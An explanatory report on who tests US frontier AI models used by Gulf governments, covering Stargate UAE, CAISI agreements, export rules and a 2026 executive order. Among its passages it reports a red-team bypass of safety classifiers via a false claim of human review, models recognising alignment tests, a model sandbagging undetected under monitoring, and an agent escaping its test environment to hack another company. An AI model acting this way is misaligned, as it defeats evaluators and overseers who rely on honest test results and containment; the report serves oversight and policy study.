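# Who Tests the US Frontier AI Models That Gulf Governments Use

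## What it means to test a frontier model, and who can do it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and US companies train many of the leading ones. Since 2025 the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have signed agreements that bring these American models into ministries, state companies and public services, in some cases on computers inside the country. Before officials use a model, somebody may have checked whether it can help a user build a weapon, or whether it gets local law right. The US developer is well placed to make the first check, and so is the US government, which tests frontier models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The second check depends on people who know the country and the task, usually at the Gulf company that supplies the system or in the government that uses it.

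### How a model reaches a government office

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages. The developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data. Pre-training on that data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and it sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Post-training then refines the model. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how the model behaves. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They or their customers can fine-tune it again later, for instance on a country's dialect, laws and official style.

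Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The leading US developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private and let customers send requests to machines run by the developer or a cloud company. Some customers obtain inference residency, a guarantee that the computation for their requests happens inside a given country or region. Moving a model to a data center in Abu Dhabi does not change its weights, so earlier tests of what the model can do still apply. The move could affect protections such as monitoring, which are separate from the weights and have to work at the new site too.

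Finally, someone builds an application around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that includes a chat interface, web access and other parts. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, lists the usual components in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026): a filter on the user's input, standing instructions to the model, a store of documents for it to consult, and a filter on the model's output. In a government office, an official may also read the answer before acting on it.

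### Why a pass at one level does not settle the next

A tester can examine the released model, a tuned variant (a version fine-tuned for one country or customer) or the whole application. Suppose a labor ministry wants an assistant to tell foreign workers whether they may change employers. The developer has tested the released model and found that it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen and answers general legal questions well. The ministry then has the model fine-tuned on 5,000 old replies by its own staff. None of the replies is a refusal, because the ministry doesn't get questions about subjects like pathogens, and 400 were written before a change in the notice period. The tuned variant may refuse less readily and may have learned the old rule. The developer's tests can't show whether either happened, because they were run on a model with different weights.

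Even if a second round of tests clears the tuned variant on both counts, the finished application can still give wrong answers. Suppose it looks up regulations in a document store that still holds last year's text. The model summarizes that text accurately, and a worker who has the right to leave reads that he does not. Testing the model alone would not have found this error, because the outdated text is in the document store.

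OpenAI acknowledges in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that fine-tuning can change how a system behaves, so risk scores may need ongoing validation, and that a risk that is acceptable in one product may be high in another. IMDA warns that an application may retrieve irrelevant documents and still give the right answer by luck, and recommends testing the components separately even when the output looks fine.

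AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singapore trial that paired 17 organizations using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The trial responded to a complaint that most testing effort had gone into models rather than applications. Part of the foundation's argument for testing applications was that connecting a model to existing data and processes creates more places where something can go wrong.

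### The kinds of test, and the access each one needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the output, though the developer may supply a special version of the model for testing. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester fine-tune the model on data they choose. White-box access exposes all of the internal computation, but a developer can provide it through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

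**Dangerous capabilities.** These tests check whether a model could give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon. A model that declines a question about nerve agents in ordinary use may still be able to answer it, so testers need a version with reduced safeguards. Developers call a model "helpful-only" if it answers all requests, even harmful ones. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave such a model to a panel of experts, who tried their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how useful the guidance was. Fine-tuning access lets testers get closer to the limit of what a model can do, because it can draw out abilities that prompting misses.

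Testers who have a model's weights can go further and fine-tune it, if they have the infrastructure. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful uses to see how dangerous a malicious actor could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the method and evidence but did not repeat the experiment, since few organizations beyond the major developers could run it.

Test results depend on the tester's effort as well as their access to the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites British government tests of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at the highest budget. Such a score is a lower bound on the model's ability, and a hurried tester will produce a low one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External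 Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was between two and three weeks. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of two Claude models had one week, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

**Strength of safeguards.** Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from causing harm. Testers mostly use red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers search systematically for inputs that produce behavior the developer wants to prevent. A tester can start with an ordinary user's access, as a real attacker would, but gets further with deeper access. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes giving American and British government testers versions ranging from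 unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful exchanges. The testers found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the material could get past the classifiers entirely. Another of their attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave British testers comparable access in 2025, including safeguard prototypes and models without safeguards.

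Test results depend on which protections were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the published safety record of a model released in September, reports jailbreak tests (attempts to talk the model out of its refusals) on the main model without the safeguards used in production. OpenAI notes that these tests measure only one layer of protection. A ministry that runs the same model with different or fewer filters cannot use those figures to determine how well its own system is protected.

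**Unwanted behavior.** Some tests look for deception, or for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The model's answers alone are weak evidence of either, so testers also want its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, and preferably its internal computation. According to OpenAI, the evaluation group Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead to the model losing abilities or being kept from release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, which is reassuring, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models that notice a test can adjust their output to appear less dangerous.

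Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to test it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Apollo Research (2026) argues that, without deeper access, governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, including for models they buy for high-stakes use.

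**Accuracy and bias on the actual task.** For this the tester needs the deployed system and its records, plus people who know the right answers. Reduced safeguards would be no help. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That will catch common faults. A fault that affects one answer in a thousand has a 0.999^200 chance, about 82%, of never appearing in 200 independent questions, and it takes some 3,000 questions to bring that chance down to 5%. (IMDA is too optimistic here: it puts the number needed to detect a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence at roughly 10,000, where the same formula gives about 92,000.)

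To test for bias, IMDA recommends comparing outcomes across groups and changing one detail, such as the applicant's nationality, in an otherwise identical case to see whether the decision changes. Neither check transfers easily from another country, because each use has its own standard of fairness. Language adds to the difficulty, since Bengio and colleagues report that models tend to perform worse in languages other than English.

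### Who is in a position to test

The developer has the weights, the safeguards and the staff who built both, but it also has a product to sell. Bengio and colleagues say developers face pressure to put speed ahead of risk management and have an incentive to keep important information private. A public disaster would also hurt the developer's business, which gives it a commercial reason to care about safety.

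Outside firms under contract bring their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that these firms add to internal testing and do not replace it. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the result. But the assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. A firm that hopes for access to the next model has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A Gulf ministry is not a party to these contracts and would ordinarily see only what OpenAI and the firm make public.

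The developer's own government cares most about its national security, so CAISI often receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. Britain's AI Security Institute says its purpose is to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their security. Neither program is meant to check whether an Emirati benefits assistant applies the right rule.

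Foreign governments get access to a frontier model when its developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that access for outside testers in general remains at the developer's discretion. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute before release, though it gave access to similar US organizations (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models and had just tested GPT-6 Astra. If Britain can be refused access, a Gulf state without a comparable record of testing can hardly count on getting it.

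Local partners sit between the developer and the state. The main ones are G42, the Abu Dhabi AI group that works with OpenAI, and HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns. A partner that builds the application can test it thoroughly, and must answer to its government if the application fails. It also wants the project to go ahead and the supply of American models to continue.

The host state has the most direct stake in correct answers, and its officials can check them against its files. But its interests do not fully match those of its residents. A government may fail an answer for being politically unwelcome, and may prefer not to publish an embarrassing result.

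Much of this work is done under confidentiality terms, so the lack of a published test is weak evidence that no test took place. The grid below therefore shows only what each tester can ordinarily examine, whether or not it has done so.

| Tester | Released model | Tuned variant | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including the weights | Everything, if it does the tuning | What the customer shares |
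| Contracted outside firm | What the developer grants | What the developer grants | What the operator grants |
| Developer's government | Reduced-safeguard versions, by agreement | Only if the developer submits it | Only if the host state allows it |
| Local partner | Ordinary use, unless the developer grants more | Ordinary use; more if it helps with the tuning | The whole system, if it builds or runs it |
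| Host state | Ordinary use, unless the developer grants more | Ordinary use, plus whatever its contract secures | The deployed system and its records |

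## What the Stargate UAE deal says about testing

Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI computers under construction in Abu Dhabi. Six companies announced it on May 22, 2025: G42, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, the chipmaker Nvidia, the network supplier Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the launch statement on the UAE president's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025).

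The published announcements, terms and rules cover power, chips and security in some detail. Their only promise about testing is in a short security paper by OpenAI, which says a "risk evaluation" will take place before each deployment of a new model. The documents don't name an outside tester or a particular test, and they don't give the UAE a right to see results.

### The site so far

The plan is for 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The cluster is part of a 5-gigawatt UAE–US AI Campus that the two countries' presidents had unveiled a week earlier. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8, 2026, that the two buildings for those 200 megawatts were complete. G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, announced their completion at a Dubai technology fair, as Al-Ittihad's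 *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) also reported. The completed buildings don't establish that any OpenAI model was running there by that date.

The rest of the campus may not be built in one place. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. Six people later told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection and the remainder to be split among several sites. Officials were considering storing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

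Dispersal would leave OpenAI's capability results intact, but somebody would have to check the filters, monitoring and access controls at each new site.

Emiratis could already use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT before the Stargate UAE deal. Separate agreements from November 2026 cover inference residency and the Abu Dhabi government's own use of the models.

### The free subscriptions that weren't

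At the launch, Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) wrongly reported that the UAE would secure ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month version, for its entire population. A week later, Emirates 24/7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, the agreement included no free individual subscriptions. The Khaleej Times traced the story to a line in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced that the UAE would be the first country "to enable ChatGPT nationwide". Residents could already choose between a free and a paid tier, so it is unclear what enabling ChatGPT nationwide would change.

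The correction is somewhat relevant to who tests what, because ordinary ChatGPT runs on the released model. OpenAI was also offering governments a version made for their own country.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI (2025) launched its OpenAI for Countries program on May 7, two weeks before Stargate UAE became the program's first partnership. The company offered to help governments build data centers in their own countries, to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens", and to keep developing security and safety controls. OpenAI and the partner country would also raise a fund for local start-ups, and the country would invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centers in the United States. OpenAI planned ten such projects for the first phase.

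The program has the openly political aim of spreading "democratic AI" and giving countries an alternative to authoritarian versions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Axios that the company hoped to bring as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails". OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

A tester could turn that definition into a test by, for example, checking whether the system in an Emirati office will help an official compile a list of the government's critics. Such a request is plausible. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a *Wired* feature on years of covert hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a firm it controlled. Large parts of DarkMatter reportedly ended up in G42.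 OpenAI has not published such a test with its definition.

The promise of a customized ChatGPT is just as unclear. OpenAI wrote that it would be "localized in their language and for their culture", but didn't explain how. It could add standing instructions and local documents to the released model, or it could fine-tune the model, in which case the earlier test results might no longer apply. OpenAI didn't publish a localization policy until February 2026. Its Stargate UAE announcement doesn't mention a customized version, only the use of "OpenAI's tools" in fields such as government, healthcare and education.

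The passage on "security and safety controls" lists data center and physical security but includes no commitment to test the models. OpenAI adds that AI safety requires respect for human rights and democratic processes, and that it is excited to explore ways for the public worldwide to help shape AI.

OpenAI published the most specific text on May 17, in a two-page paper called *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*. Under the heading on model security, the company describes hardware protections, cryptography and defenses against insiders and supply-chain attacks. Under the one on personnel oversight, it promises that nobody will get access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. The third and last heading, "Pre-Deployment Reviews", covers two sentences. In the first, OpenAI recognizes that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with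 certain deployment environments" under its Preparedness Framework, its in-house policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second reads: "Each deployment of new models will undergo risk evaluation prior to deployment."

This is a real commitment, and it could have consequences. Taken at its word, OpenAI might decide that a model is fit for release in general but too dangerous to place in Abu Dhabi. Still, the wording leaves a lot open:

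- **The evaluator.** OpenAI doesn't identify one. The reference to its own framework suggests that the company does the evaluating itself.
- **The object.** The concern about "deployment environments" suggests a judgment about whether a site is secure enough to hold a given model. OpenAI could make that judgment by combining test results it already has with a security audit, without running a single new test on the model.
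- **The trigger.** OpenAI promises an evaluation for "new models". A released model that OpenAI later fine-tunes for one government may or may not count as new.
- **The audience.** OpenAI doesn't undertake to show the result to the host state, or to anyone else.

OpenAI stresses coordination with the US government in all three texts. The security paper is the most specific, singling out the agencies "overseeing export controls". Axios likewise reported that the US government had approved the deal and that its authority over such projects comes from export controls. None of OpenAI's three texts describes a US government role in testing the models bound for Abu Dhabi.

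OpenAI does mention testing when it has a testing relationship to announce. In a 2026 statement on its national security partnerships, OpenAI described a growing partnership with the British government "around cyber, testing and evaluation". The same passage lists nine countries or groups of institutions with trusted access to its cyber defense program, and the UAE is not among them.

Companies rarely publish contracts like those behind Stargate UAE, so the contracts could still contain testing terms. OpenAI's usual pre-release tests also cover any generally released model that is used in Abu Dhabi. The public record is therefore no reason to think the models are untested, but an Emirati official can't learn from published documents what was tested for the UAE in particular.

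### The conditions on the chips

The US government has leverage over the project because exporting Nvidia's most advanced chips to the UAE requires a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, unless the recipient is exempt. American officials worried mainly about China. CSIS explained before the deal that smuggling was only one risk, since a Chinese firm might also use the chips remotely while they stay in Abu Dhabi. Storing a model's weights abroad also gives thieves another place to steal them from.

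The same study suggested that export conditions could secure commitments to "the responsible development and deployment of AI" as well as to cybersecurity. So the idea of using chips to bargain over how AI is developed and used was around by early 2025, but the governments agreed to something narrower.

When the UAE and US presidents unveiled the campus on May 15, 2025, the UAE committed to preventing diversion, the transfer of chips or computing power to people the US has not approved. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), also provides for stricter know-your-customer checks on whoever uses the computers and reserves the capacity for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that, according to the White House, the UAE also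 agreed to align its national security rules with America's and to finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

The agreement between the two governments is called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's four-paragraph public summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, calls for "robust US security standards and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure" and for a working group to monitor progress. The summary does not address how models behave, and its closest reference, the word "responsibly", is about deploying infrastructure.

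The first large approval for G42 itself came in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the requirements attached to earlier authorizations as physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion measures, though a reporting duty could in principle extend to incidents involving a model's behavior.

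BIS rewrote the arrangement in July 2026. Under the rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

| Recipient | Limits |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
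| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Extends to their subsidiaries |

Other companies can apply to join the list, and BIS judges them on US national security and foreign policy interests, including their record of compliance. Every company on the list is still subject to separate rules that restrict certain end uses and end users. The rule sets no conditions on how a model behaves, and it doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI and BIS belong to the same department.

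It also gives up some leverage. A license is an obvious place to attach a condition, and neither the Emirati ministries nor Stargate UAE's two operators now need one for these chips. Washington has kept more leverage over G42. To stay on the list after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must either "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define "become U.S. companies". BIS could ask about testing at that point, though nothing in its stated criteria suggests that it will.

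G42 has volunteered for closer surveillance of its chips and is piloting a "Common Operating Picture". The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes this as a way for US partners to see in real time who is using American chips in the UAE. Cryptographic methods track every workload and every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). This could be strong evidence that no unauthorized customer is using the chips, but it would not show whether an authorized customer, such as a health ministry, was getting sound answers.

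The embassy does mention binding standards on "responsible AI", but they come from Microsoft's 2024 assurance agreement with G42, which is a separate deal.

### Whether American operation is an assurance

Defenders of the deal responded to doubts about handing this technology to the UAE by saying that Americans would run it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Washington would authorize advanced data centers in the UAE only with operators it had approved, and named OpenAI and Oracle among them (The National, 2025). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion to China. He added that AI hardware was too bulky to smuggle like diamonds in a briefcase.

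There is a good argument that American operation does more for safety than Lutnick or Sacks claimed, because secure operation keeps a test valid after the model has left the laboratory. If somebody copied OpenAI's model and retrained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, OpenAI's published results would no longer describe the model in use. An operator that controls the weights can prevent this. It can also repair a filter after an attack, cut off an abusive customer, or withdraw the model. Nobody can do those things reliably for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

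The argument holds only if the test took place and covered the right thing. Security preserves a model's faults along with its good qualities. An assistant for foreign workers that relies on last year's labor law will give the same wrong answer however well its data center is guarded. OpenAI's own security paper covers model security and pre-deployment review under separate headings. Sacks was answering a question about chips going to China, and most of the deal's critics were asking about the same thing, so neither side had much reason to bring up how the models would behave in a ministry.

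Even the security half of the assurance is open to question. The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data center in late 2024, where company representatives told them its controls matched typical US commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but doubted whether commercial-grade security in either country would be enough as models improve and state-backed attackers adapt. Their visit predates Stargate UAE, which may have tighter security.

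Having American companies operate the site also adds no independent evaluator. OpenAI trains the models, sells access to them, evaluates their risks and helps run the site. Oracle's published role is to operate the cluster and does not include evaluating what runs on it.

The controls that keep intruders out can also hinder Emirati testers. An examiner from Abu Dhabi who wanted to fine-tune a model to find its limits, or try it with reduced safeguards, would need the same "direct approval" from OpenAI as anybody else. The UAE is freer to test the applications its own agencies build, and there may be many of them. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the launch that Stargate UAE would let every government agency connect its data to the most advanced models.

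## What the US government tests, and for whom

CAISI has agreements to test frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, including before release. A ministry in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh that uses one of these companies' models may be using one that American officials have already tested. CAISI tests the models for the United States, mainly to see how much they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Neither the announcement of its latest agreements nor the June 2026 executive order on frontier models provides for testing versions tuned for foreign governments or applications built on those versions. Neither document gives host states a right to see results.

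### The agreements

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, said CAISI had also renegotiated its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships continue under updated memorandums of understanding.

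It is hard to find out what the renegotiation changed. In August 2026, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to explain reports that CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements (Khanna 2026).

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older name is still the familiar one. The change was probably made because of an executive order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence".

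### How a test works

Under the agreements, a developer can submit a model to CAISI before public release, and CAISI can also assess it afterward. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs these evaluations toward "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The agreements also support work in classified settings, where testers can presumably use questions whose answers are secret. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

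NIST describes the agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements. They also keep the government informed about AI capabilities and competition with other countries. NIST's description mentions no standard that a model must pass, and a developer may release a model without fixing the problems CAISI finds. A foreign buyer who hears that CAISI tested a model therefore knows that officials examined it, but not whether they were satisfied with the results.

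By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST gave only the total, so it is unclear how many covered models that Gulf governments now use, or how long testers had for each evaluation.

### The results CAISI publishes

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models than about American ones. NIST's list of CAISI news includes a joint pre-deployment test with Britain's AI Security Institute, from before CAISI took its current name in 2025. Since then, the evaluations whose summaries name a model have been of Chinese models.

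Those reports include some figures on American models for comparison. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, against the leading US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests of hacking ability.

In one test, the models had to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in browser software. The most capable US models reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Kimi K3 never reached it. In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The leading US models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17. The two best models finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 finished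 it once.

An official in Abu Dhabi should not expect the same behavior from the public versions of these US models, which have system-level safeguards on. The testers had switched those safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The scores therefore mostly measure how dangerous a model could be if its protections failed, which is what the US government wants to know.

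Anthropic restructured its safeguards after an attack by the two institutes, according to its 2025 account of working with them. The Kimi K3 report does not record any change by an American developer. A fix like Anthropic's reaches every customer behind the same safeguards, including Gulf customers who never hear about the test. Such fixes are probably the main thing host states gain from CAISI's work, though a ministry whose system uses different filters may not benefit.

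### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days.

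Under the order, the government gets a covered model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The 30 days come before that release, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long such partners can keep the model to themselves, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out, so a covered model might never reach the public.

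The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory license. But companies have strong reasons to cooperate. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and argues that such steps together amount to licensing. A Gulf government that plans a service around a new American model has to allow for a similar delay.

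CAISI has a minor part in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and they consult the Commerce Department through NIST. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. It also reported that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, though CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI resume publication (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

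The pause can't have covered everything, because CAISI published reports on two Chinese models in July. Khanna complained that the newer reports left out propaganda and censorship, although CAISI is supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan. He also objected to the turnover in CAISI's leadership. One head lasted four days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. CAISI isn't offering foreign governments a testing relationship, and this turnover would make one hard to rely on.

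### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the US had finalized its voluntary tests, which measure the hacking ability of the most advanced US models (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters). The official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results.

Officials had good reason to worry about hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company.

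*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. The White House had previewed it to large developers and largely left out open-source ones.

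Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The defendants in its *Complaint* (2026) include the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls chip exports to the UAE.

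Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. On October 30 the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026) reports in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld 30 records, citing national security among other grounds.

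The administration has publicly explained little more than that, although the order makes the benchmarking process classified and promises developers confidentiality for the models they hand over. There is a sensible case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the test tasks could train its model on them, or train it to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government that knew them would learn which abilities worry the NSA. But these risks don't explain why the White House has to withhold the legal basis or the rules on who gets the results. CAISI and its British partner published the design, scores and number of attempts for their hacking tests of Kimi K3 without revealing a usable attack.

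The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified benchmark but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. The paper recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

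The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse. It argues that a president could use secret rules to give political friends early access or to delay a company he dislikes. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Just Security is skeptical because it expects the leading developers to benefit from a voluntary system whose rules they help write.

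The federation's complaint matters more to a foreign customer than the other two do. If the NSA sets the threshold badly, the error will affect every country that uses the model, and a foreign government is even less likely than an American researcher to notice it.

### What reaches a Gulf government

NIST's announcement of the agreements mentions "post-deployment assessment and other research". That is broad enough for CAISI to examine a model OpenAI had fine-tuned for Abu Dhabi, if OpenAI submitted it. NIST does not mention such a case or any duty to submit tuned variants, though the unpublished terms could go further.

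The executive order is even less suited to tuned models. Further training on Emirati dialect and regulations probably wouldn't make a model much better at hacking, so the NSA would have little reason to examine it again. But the same training might make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a benchmark for hacking ability could fail to detect that at all.

American agencies get more help than Gulf ministries when they buy AI. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation at the procurement stage. NIST's list includes no similar arrangement with a Gulf ministry. It would be natural for a host state to ask for one, but its officials might hesitate because American evaluators would need to see the ministry's documents, and perhaps its case files, to test a finished application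 properly, and some of CAISI's partners are intelligence agencies.

The order lets agencies share their assessments of models' hacking ability "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It does not mention foreign governments, and its last section denies everyone an enforceable right under it. A host state could still learn of a result from the developer, if the nondisclosure terms allow, or from Washington through diplomatic or intelligence channels, but neither route would leave a public trace. A Gulf company might conceivably become a trusted partner, since the order does not define the term, but that would give it early access to a model and not necessarily the test results.

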